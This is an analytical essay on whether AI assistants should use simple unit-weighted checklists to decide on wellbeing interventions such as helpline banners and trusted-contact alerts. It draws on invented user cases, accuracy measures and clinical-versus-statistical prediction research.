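# Should AI assistants use simple additive risk scores to decide when to intervene on a user's wellbeing?

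## What an additive risk score is and where an assistant would use one

To calculate an additive risk score, someone goes through a list of warning signs, adds points for each one present, and acts if the total is high enough. The calculation takes seconds, and anyone can check it. Hospitals have used such scores to judge suicide risk, and some universities have screened applicants with similar formulas.

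Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, face a similar decision. Some of their users write about loneliness, grief or thoughts of suicide, and the company has to decide in advance when the assistant should do more than continue the conversation. A wellbeing trigger is the rule for deciding this, and an intervention is the action that follows. Interventions range from a gentler reply, through helpline banners and human review, to a message to another person.

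### One conversation, four ways to decide

An invented user, Martin, opens a chat late on a Thursday evening. His employer made him redundant on Monday, and he wants help with a farewell email to his colleagues. The assistant drafts one. Martin asks for a warmer version and mentions that he lives alone and has not spoken to anybody since he cleared his desk. Two messages later, he writes that he can't see any of it getting better. Then he asks whether the email should name his old supervisor.

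Suppose the provider uses a checklist of five items: hopelessness, a stated plan to end one's life, a recent loss, isolation, and saying goodbye. Each item present adds one point, regardless of its importance (these are unit weights), and the user sees a helpline banner if the total reaches the threshold of 3. Martin feels hopeless, has had a recent loss and is isolated, so he scores 3 and sees the banner.

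Even this small sum depends on how someone reads the items. Martin's email is a goodbye, so it could count as a farewell unless the item covers only farewells that sound final, and whoever writes the checklist has to specify that. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a set of clinician-led rules for mental-health chatbots, makes a similar distinction by treating "I can't take it anymore" as a crisis signal when the person means their life, but not when they mean a breakup. If the hopelessness item is read just as strictly, Martin's hopelessness, which may be about the job market, doesn't count, so his score drops to 2 and the banner disappears.

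A score with learned weights uses the same list of items but changes how many points each one gets. The provider collects old conversations whose true status reviewers have established, then uses a statistical model to estimate how much each item helps distinguish true cases from the rest. A second invented user, Ruth, illustrates the difference. She is chatting about recipes when she mentions that she has a plan to end her life and no longer expects anything to improve. The learned weights below are also invented.

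| Item | Unit weight | Learned weight | Martin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 1 | 2 | present | present |
| Stated plan | 1 | 5 | absent | present |
| Recent loss | 1 | 1 | present | absent |
| Isolation | 1 | 1 | present | absent |
| Saying goodbye | 1 | 3 | absent | absent |
| Total, unit weights (threshold 3) | | | 3 | 2 |
| Total, learned weights (threshold 5) | | | 4 | 7 |

With unit weights, Martin gets the banner and Ruth does not, which is surely the wrong way round. Clinicians have made the same complaint about a real checklist, SAD PERSONS, whose name is an acronym of its ten risk factors. Campbell (2004), in *Revised ‘SAD PERSONS’ helps assess suicide risk*, compared a depressed man who has an organised plan with an elderly widower who has dementia and a physical illness. By Campbell's count both men score 4, though the man with the plan is in much greater danger.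 Campbell proposed abolishing the scoring and keeping the list as a reminder of what to ask about. Learned weights are a milder remedy because they keep the score but let some factors count more than others.

A clinician could read Martin's conversation as a whole instead of adding up points. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the clinical method, in which a person considers the data informally, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a view. They contrast it with the mechanical method, which uses a formal procedure, such as an equation, to turn the same data into an answer. The clinician might give weight to things that are on no list, such as Martin fussing over the tone of the email and still caring what his supervisor thinks. She might conclude that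 he is having a terrible week and that the assistant should ask him directly how he is coping, while another clinician might want the banner as well.

The remaining option is to give a language model the transcript and ask for a single verdict. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI therapist called Ash, includes a prompt that does this. It tells the model to act as an expert clinical psychologist and answer 1 if the conversation should be flagged for suicide or self-harm risk and 0 if not. The instructions deliberately include opposing warnings, that a flag is jarring and distressing for someone who is not suicidal and that a person may deny or play down a real risk. The model could flag Martin or not. Its verdict is an overall judgment like the clinician's, because no fixed formula links the signs to the answer. But software produces it, so it doesn't fit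 neatly into Grove and Meehl's division.

### The measures

One small table is enough to define most of the terms needed to compare these four methods. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations in full and agree that 100 are true cases, meaning that the target (here, thoughts of suicide) is present. The checklist flagged 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
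|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of conversations in which the target is truly present | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the trigger flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the trigger leaves alone | 855 / 900 = 95% |
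| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged conversations that are true cases | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | How many times more common a flag is among true cases than among non-cases | 80% / 5% = 16 |

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both calculations start with the same 80 conversations. Sensitivity matters to a user in trouble, who needs the trigger to fire, while PPV matters to a reviewer who wants to know how likely a flagged conversation is to be real. Engineers tend to call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses those words in a footnote, which acknowledges that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

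The base rate in the table is far too high for a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, PPV falls as the base rate falls, because there are more non-cases to produce false alarms for each true case.

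The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If we use only the flags, the true case scores higher in 80% × 95% = 76% of pairs and ties in another 23%, so the AUC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. A fuller calculation needs the scores from 0 to 5, which would break many of those ties and change the figure.

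AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. The division destroys calibration, which is the agreement between the probability attached to a score and the rate observed at that score. In the table, 64% of flagged conversations are true cases, so a provider that attaches a probability of 64% to a flag is well calibrated at that point, while 90% would be too high. An additive score on its own has no probability attached, so Martin's 3 out of 5 does not mean a 60% chance of anything.

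### Choosing the signs, combining them, setting the threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) distinguishes three parts of any yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a patient has cancer or an aeroplane wing has a crack: which signs to look at, how to combine them, and how much evidence should be enough for action. People who argue about checklists often confuse the three.

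Choosing the signs includes defining them, as Martin's farewell email showed.

An additive score uses unit weights to combine evidence. Swets and colleagues describe counting symptoms as about the simplest way to do this. More elaborate statistical methods weight each item by its predictive power and its independence from the others, so that the same information isn't counted twice. Martin's checklist doesn't make this adjustment. He has spoken to nobody all week because he lost the job where he used to speak to people, so he gets two points for what may be one fact.

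An assistant can also combine signals without adding them. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* puts a conversation in the top tier if it contains any crisis signal. Otherwise, it grades psychological distress and impaired functioning separately, and high grades on both count for no more than the higher one alone. A stated plan like Ruth's would presumably count as a crisis signal under such rules, so nobody would need to estimate a weight for it.

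The threshold for acting can change even when the evidence and the method of reading it stay the same. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammography. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 but alarm 50. Statistics alone cannot settle whether catching the 15 extra cancers is worth the 30 extra false alarms, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

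Revisions tend to change several of these things at once. The original SAD PERSONS scale gives one point for each of ten items, and one common set of cut-offs starts high risk at 7. *Predicting Suicide Attempts With the SAD PERSONS Scale* (Bolton, Spiwak and Sareen, 2012) describes a modified version that replaces the "sickness" item with stated future intent, doubles the points for four items, and starts high risk at 9 out of 14. If the modified scale does better in a hospital, the improvement could come from the new item, the weights or the cut-offs, and we can't tell which by comparing the two totals.

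Developers repair AI triggers in a similar way. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI was tuning the thresholds in response. That may well help, but underestimating severity is a fault in how the classifier reads or combines the evidence, and a lower threshold compensates by blocking milder content across the board.

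The argument for unit weights concerns only how to combine variables. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, assumed that experts choose the variables and know which way each one points, and found that the exact weights then matter surprisingly little. A provider that accepts this argument still has to decide which warning signs to include, because no weighting scheme can add one that was left out.

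### Where the trigger sits

In deployed assistants, the trigger may run alongside the model that writes the replies. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from this separate system, not from Claude directly. It adds a preference that bears on the threshold, which is that the company would sooner offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

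OpenAI uses an automated trigger as the first step toward a much heavier intervention, alerting someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the situation. The contact gets a short message, without any of the chat, only if the staff also see a possible serious concern. According to the steps in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the automated flag alone never leads to a message. It determines which conversations staff may read, and they use their overall judgment to decide whether to notify the contact.

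An additive score could replace the automated part of either arrangement. A language model could also mark each of the five items present or absent, and ordinary code could add them up. The provider could then see which items produced a flag and debate each one, which would not be possible with only a 0 or 1.

Whether an assistant should use such a score remains an open question, partly because two bodies of work are in tension. Psychologists have found for decades that crude formulas are hard to beat, though Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, calls them a strong baseline and not always the best method. Yet NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health practitioners in England, rejects the use of scales to predict suicide.

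Neither Dawes's conclusion nor the English guidance carries over neatly to a chat window. In the studies behind Dawes's conclusion, the formula and the human judge worked from the same coded facts, such as grades and test scores. Martin's facts are remarks in a conversation about an email, and a person or a program has to code them before they can be added up. The English guidance is about predicting what patients will do and deciding who gets treatment. A banner offers a phone number to someone who seems to be in distress tonight, without predicting what he will do, and Martin can dismiss it. A message to his sister would be much closer to the decisions the guidance covers. Dawes also could not, in 1979, test unit weights against a language model that reads the whole conversation, an alternative that a provider would now have to consider.

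## Deciding what to detect and what each flag will do

A provider could build Martin's checklist to detect whether his conversation contains signs that he is thinking about suicide, or to predict whether he will attempt suicide in the next few weeks. The provider needs quite different evidence to check the accuracy of detection than to check the accuracy of prediction.

People check a detector by reading conversations and labeling each one for whether the target is present. They may disagree, but the transcript is supposed to contain everything they need. Checking a predictor requires finding out what happened to users afterwards, including those who never opened the app again, and a chat company may know little more about a user than an email address. Suppose Ruth writes that she has a plan to end her life, and a year later she has not attempted suicide. A detector that flagged her was right,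 because she did write it. A prediction that she would make an attempt would count as an error, even if the flag had brought the help that prevented one.

Companies describe their triggers sometimes as detection and sometimes as forecasting. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent is about detection. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a plan to contact emergency services when a conversation with its assistant suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide, which is a forecast about the next few hours. Labels from people who read transcripts can show whether a trigger finds alarming conversations, but not how many of those conversations come before an attempt. For most interventions, a provider is probably better off aiming at detection, since it can check the result.

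Some risks take more text to detect than others. A user can state a plan in one message, but one message may not be enough to identify mania. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says he can drive around the clock because he feels invincible after two nights without sleep, which ChatGPT might have taken for play. Heavy reliance on the assistant may only become visible over weeks. The provider therefore has to decide whether to assess each message, conversation or user, and over what period.

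The period over which points are counted matters more for an additive score than for most triggers, because points accumulate. Many people will mention a loss, an evening alone and a hopeless mood over a month of chatting. A threshold of 3 that is sensible for one conversation would flag many of them if the provider added up points for the whole month.

### What each intervention costs when the trigger is wrong

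What the assistant should detect also depends on what the flag will do. A false alarm is a small nuisance if it only changes the tone of a reply, but it is more serious if it alerts the user's mother.

| Intervention | Harm of a false alarm | Harm of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | An ordinary question gets a guarded or solemn answer | The assistant carries on as if nothing had happened, or helps with something dangerous |
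| Helpline banner | The user sees a number he doesn't need and may feel watched | Someone who would have called never sees the number |
| Routing to another model | The user loses the model he chose, perhaps in the middle of a thought | A less careful model handles the hardest part of the conversation |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Nobody at the company learns of the danger |
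| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | A relative hears something private or untrue, and the user may stop confiding in anyone | The person best placed to help doesn't know |
| Call to emergency services | Strangers arrive at the door of someone who was safe | Help doesn't come in time |

The harm of a miss depends on what other safeguards are in place. Failing to show a banner does little harm if the model already gives a helpline number in its reply, but it could do a great deal if the banner is the only safeguard. A later section uses these harms to set a threshold.

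### Replies and banners

Anthropic trains Claude to respond to distress with care and to point people toward human support, while a separate classifier triggers a helpline banner. The banner lists helplines for the user's region, which Anthropic draws from a network that the company ThroughLine maintains across more than 170 countries. Anthropic tells users that it doesn't send their conversations to the helplines and that using or dismissing the banner doesn't affect their account.

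Anthropic's protocol includes fiction about suicide and requests for guidance on helping someone else in distress, so a novelist working on a bleak chapter can see the banner without the classifier having made a mistake. The classifier's target is closer to "a helpline might be useful here" than to "this user is suicidal". That seems right for a banner that anyone can dismiss, but it would be a terrible basis for messaging a relative. If an engineer later reused the same flag for a heavier intervention, that intervention would also apply to the novelists and worried friends.

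After the banner has appeared, it won't appear again for about two hours. This avoids nagging people, but it also means that someone who dismisses a banner triggered by a short story and then, forty minutes later, writes about a plan of his own won't see a second one and has to rely on Claude's reply. A provider could prevent this by letting the most serious items override the quiet period.

OpenAI has concentrated more on the replies. It writes what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the features of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad ways for the model to respond. As OpenAI explained in October 2025, these cover three areas:

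- **Psychosis and mania.** This taxonomy also covers less severe signs, such as isolated delusions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and its suicide work already dealt with the most acute form of depression.
- **Suicide and self-harm.** Here OpenAI looks for thoughts of suicide and also for "aggregate signs" of interest in it.
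- **Emotional reliance.** The taxonomy tries to separate healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

Some signs only make sense together, and they may appear days apart. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier parts of a user's history that are relevant to a serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises, for example to refuse a request that would look harmless on its own. In OpenAI's internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score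 matters because a false note about an earlier conversation can make a harmless question look dangerous.

### Switching models

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models take longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

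Users noticed the model switching, and some disliked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). He explained that the system switches models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Switching seems like a mild intervention, but someone attached to a particular model may be more affected by the switch than by a banner, and it may come when they are most upset.

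In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, which also ended the rerouting of distressed users on those plans. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, matched or beat the reasoning models on most of the company's safety benchmarks. If that holds up in real conversations, the decision makes sense, since there's no point in detecting distress to switch to a model that is no better. A provider should therefore recheck whether an intervention helps whenever the default model changes, even if the trigger stays the same.

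### Reviewers, parents and chosen contacts

The heavier interventions all begin with an automated flag and, for now, put a person between the flag and the outside world.

In September 2025, OpenAI began alerting parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. If the automated system detects possible signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation and contacts the parent by email, text message or push alert if they see acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that this is better than staying silent. The alerts are on by default. A parent can't read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified.

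In July 2026, Meta launched parental alerts in four countries for teenagers who use Meta AI. A dedicated AI system flags conversations such as those with a clear, even if subtle, reference to self-harm, and staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta says it is doing this review while it improves its detection, so the review may not be permanent. Reviewers are told to alert the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, which works like a low threshold applied by the reviewers rather than the software.

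For adults, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, which also requires a human review before every message. The user names one adult, and the feature stays off unless that person accepts within a week. After a flag, ChatGPT warns the user and suggests ways to approach the contact himself, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. In its published sample message, OpenAI names the user, says that he discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and warns that the system may have misread him.

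ChatGPT warns the user before a person reviews the conversation. This is fair to the user, and OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to the reviewers without this warning. But it means that reviewers can't undo every false alarm. If the software flags Martin by mistake, he learns, perhaps at midnight, that ChatGPT may contact his sister, and a reviewer forty minutes later can only stop the message to her. So the specificity of the automated step matters even though people make the final decision.

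The target may also have changed. At launch, OpenAI described the concern as self-harm, while its current help page refers to suicide. These are different targets, because many people who injure themselves do not want to die. If the new wording reflects a new rule, labels that reviewers made under the old rule no longer match what the system is meant to detect.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was working out when it might do so for a teenager, for example if there is an imminent threat to life and it can't reach a parent. Meta already refers such cases to emergency services when they appear in Facebook and Instagram posts, and did so more than 19,000 times in 2025. It is now building the same process for conversations with its assistant, for both adults and teenagers.

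### How the signals are combined

None of this explains how these companies turn signs in a conversation into a flag. Anthropic names the kinds of conversation its classifier looks for but gives no weights, threshold or error rates. OpenAI describes combining signals across conversations but gives no rule for combining them and no figure for how long the safety summaries last. Meta refers to signals it developed with experts. An outsider can't tell whether any of these systems uses an additive score, and quite possibly none does.

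The nearest thing to a published count is Instagram's alert for parents, described in Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). A parent gets an alert after their teen makes "a few searches" for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. This is a unit-weighted score with one kind of item, counted repeatedly. Meta chose the threshold after studying search behaviour and consulting its advisers. It wanted to err on the side of caution without sending so many alerts that parents stop taking them seriously. Meta doesn't publish the number of searches or the length of the period, which may be sensible because teenagers could stay just below a known limit, but it leaves parents unable to tell what an alert means.

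Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results for their models' replies, but these don't measure how well a separate classifier flags users. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model scored 0.976 on emotional reliance in deliberately difficult cases, up from 0.507. That score is the share of replies that a grading model found free of content OpenAI's policies forbid. A model could score 100% on such a test while the classifier missed half the users it should flag.

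### A trigger can't reach people who never switched it on

A notice can go to a trusted contact only if the user has chosen one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that in September 2026, four months after Trusted Contact launched, the reporter, her editor and several other users had never heard about it from ChatGPT. A colleague then signed up as a new user, and the app asked her to pick a voice but never mentioned the feature. When asked about it, the chatbot answered that the feature might belong to another app, and it corrected this only after the reporter insisted. The conversation seems to have been in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work yet, which may explain some of the confusion.

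OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The adoption rate matters as much as the trigger's accuracy. If, hypothetically, only 5% of at-risk users had a contact in place, a trigger that flagged every at-risk user would still lead to a message for only 5% of them.

OpenAI's spokesperson added that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, which is a late point to set it up. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. People in her peer support groups had asked for something they could set up in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those who have told nobody may be the least willing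 to name a contact.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a person. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in a ChatGPT persona. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line, but it's unclear whether she ever contacted it. If the only intervention is a helpline number, her case would count as correctly detected in an evaluation, even though the response after detection was weak. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

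### How good are the labels?

Whatever the target, someone has to label which conversations count as true cases, and everything else, including the learned weights and measured sensitivity, depends on those labels. If the labels are unreliable, a trigger can match them closely and still be wrong about users.

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a model's response was desirable, not how much danger the user was in, so we can't infer from this how well they would agree on Martin. Two people will also often agree by chance, which makes the figure less impressive than it looks. If two clinicians each called 80% of responses desirable at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Agreement of 75% would then be only (75 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about a fifth, of the way from chance to perfect agreement.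 If each called half the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 75% would be halfway to perfect agreement. We can't tell from OpenAI's percentages alone which case is closer.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. A common minimum for reliability is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to ADHD.

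Much of this disagreement came from different standards rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. Adding more raters wouldn't fix this, but a provider could fix some of it by choosing a standard and writing it down.

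The psychiatrists also rated the severity and likelihood of a possible harm separately, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on one overall sense of risk. If clinicians mark the five items on Martin's checklist the same way, a worrying conversation may get several points from a single impression, and the total will overstate the evidence.

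Clearer instructions seem to help, up to a point. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians rated chatbots with a shared rubric, and a language model using the same rubric matched their consensus most of the time. But the clinicians disagreed 34% of the time on how well a chatbot guided users to human care. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same chatbot turn, and 0.49 between a clinician and a language-model judge. The higher correlation doesn't show that the model has better clinical judgment, because a consistent judge whose ratings fall near the middle of the clinicians' range can agree with each clinician more than they agree with one another, and can share any mistake they have in common.

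All of these studies are about the chatbot's behaviour. Labels for the user's state could be better, at least for a stated plan, because a reader can point to the sentence that states it. They are likely to be worse for emotional reliance and delusion, which have no agreed outcome to check against. A transcript can show that someone talks to the assistant every night, but not whether he has stopped seeing his friends or never had many. A man who writes that his employer is monitoring his laptop may be deluded, or he may be right. For reliance and delusion, it seems wise to use a flag only to change the assistant's reply, such as by adding a question about the other people in the user's life, and not to alert anyone else.

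### A specification for Martin's checklist

A provider should be able to write all this down before choosing any weights. Here are two invented specifications for Martin's case, one for the helpline banner and one for a message to his sister, supposing he had named her as his contact.

| | Helpline banner | Message to his sister |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The user expresses thoughts of ending his own life; fiction and worry about someone else don't count | The user states a plan or intention to end his own life |
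| Unit | One conversation, scored again after every message | One conversation, so that reviewers read no more than they need |
| Time window | The last 24 hours | The last 24 hours |
| Action | Show the banner and ask him directly how he is; after that, wait two hours unless a stated plan appears | Warn him, have two trained reviewers read the conversation within an hour, and write to her only if both see a serious concern |
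| Owner | A named clinical lead, who approves every change to the items or the threshold | The head of the review team, who answers for each message sent |

Each flag needs an owner because people change its triggers over time. Someone adds an item after a bad case, someone else lowers a threshold after a complaint, and a year later nobody can explain why the banner appears. In some places the law will also require someone to be accountable for the flag.

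Under this specification, Martin is not a true case. He wrote that he couldn't see things getting better but never mentioned ending his life, so the banner triggered by his 3 points is a false alarm, though a minor one. If the provider had chosen "would benefit from talking to someone tonight" as its target, reviewers might well have labelled his conversation a true case and the banner a success. Ruth is a true case under either target, but the unit-weighted checklist gives her only 2 points and misses her.

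## When equal weights match or beat expert judgment

Although any competent clinician would surely have done better than the checklist did with Ruth, psychologists have repeatedly found that simple formulas predict as well as experts or better over many cases. Some of those formulas were as crude as the checklist.

### Twenty-one factors and two psychiatrists

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had previously held a job. He scored each factor 1 or 0 and added up the scores, so every factor had equal weight. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than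 five.

Burgess also compared his tally with two prison psychiatrists, who judged each man likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. When they called a man unlikely to violate, one psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. The tally predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors, and those predictions were right 86% of the time. When they called a man likely to violate, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the tally 51%. The tally therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist for each kind of prediction. Its task was also harder, because it had to classify every man, including those the psychiatrists could call uncertain.

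This is the earliest study that the psychologist Paul Meehl found for his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which discusses about a dozen others. Meehl considered only predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, where the clinician and the formula have the same information. That information could include test results and a clinician's notes from an interview, such as what she saw in a patient's face. Meehl was comparing ways of combining the information, and he concluded that on such problems the formula would never do worse than the clinician.

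### Dawes's comparison of weights

A formula could win because it has good weights or simply because it is a formula. Dawes separated these explanations by comparing six ways of making the same predictions:

- **Judge:** the average person making the prediction.
- **Model of the judge:** a formula fitted to the judge's own predictions, which imitates how he usually weighs the items.
- **Random weights:** the average of 10,000 formulas with randomly chosen weights, where Dawes and a colleague fixed only the direction of each item.
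- **Equal weights:** the same weight for every item.
- **Cross-validated regression:** weights learned from some cases and tested on others.
- **Optimal weights:** weights fitted in hindsight to the same cases they predict, which nobody could have had in advance.

The numbers below are validities, which are correlations between the predictions and the outcome. A validity of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

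| Prediction | Judge | Model of judge | Random | Equal | Cross-validated regression | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
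| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Dawes also checked whether any individual judges beat equal weights. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis did, and none did better than regression. None of the Illinois students beat equal weights at predicting grades.

The faculty ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the correlation of 0.48 for equal weights.

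Regression did better than equal weights in the first row, with 0.46 against 0.34. That data set had 861 psychiatric patients and 11 scores from a personality test, or about 78 patients per score. The Illinois grades came from 90 students and 10 items, or nine students per item, and there equal weights were slightly ahead. For the faculty ratings, regression learned three weights from half of the 111 students and did worse than equal weights by 0.10. These results fit the idea that learned weights need a lot of data, though a handful of comparisons can't prove it. A provider with thousands of reliably labelled true cases would have data more like the psychiatric study's than the student data sets.

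### What later reviews found

William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 comparisons between clinicians and formulas. By Recht's account, the formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Meehl emphasised how rarely clinicians won, putting the figure at not more than 5 percent in a 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. But if ties are included, clinicians did at least as well as the formula in about 54% of the comparisons. A smaller review in 2006 by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same in 48 comparisons. Formulas did better in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

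Even a formula that only matches clinicians' judgment is useful to a provider that has to assess millions of conversations, because nobody could hire enough clinicians to read them all. The match is a weaker argument for using a formula at the human review stage, where a clinician is already reading the conversation.

The results favor formulas more strongly in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with experts in 25 samples from 17 studies. For job performance, the average validity was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula. The experts did better in only one sample, of 38 students, where their validity was 0.74 and the formula's was 0.54.

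Many of those formulas used learned weights, which predict better on the cases they were learned from than on new ones. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The stricter correction estimates how well weights learned once would predict outcomes for new applicants. It narrowed the formulas' lead over expert judgment for job performance to a validity of 0.40 against 0.28, and eliminated the lead for career advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. Eight of the 25 comparisons used unit weights, which need no such correction. The unit-weighted formula had the higher validity in all eight, averaging 0.33 against 0.23. Some of these comparisons share the same applicants, so the eight results are not all independent.

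The evidence from medical diagnosis is much less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. No rule in any comparison both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more people of the disease. One possible reason is that doctors can examine the patient and often find out fairly soon whether they were right, while admissions officers wait years. If a wellbeing trigger is meant for detection, its task is arguably closer to diagnosis than to parole or admissions, so the provider shouldn't assume that a formula would beat a clinician who reads the transcript.

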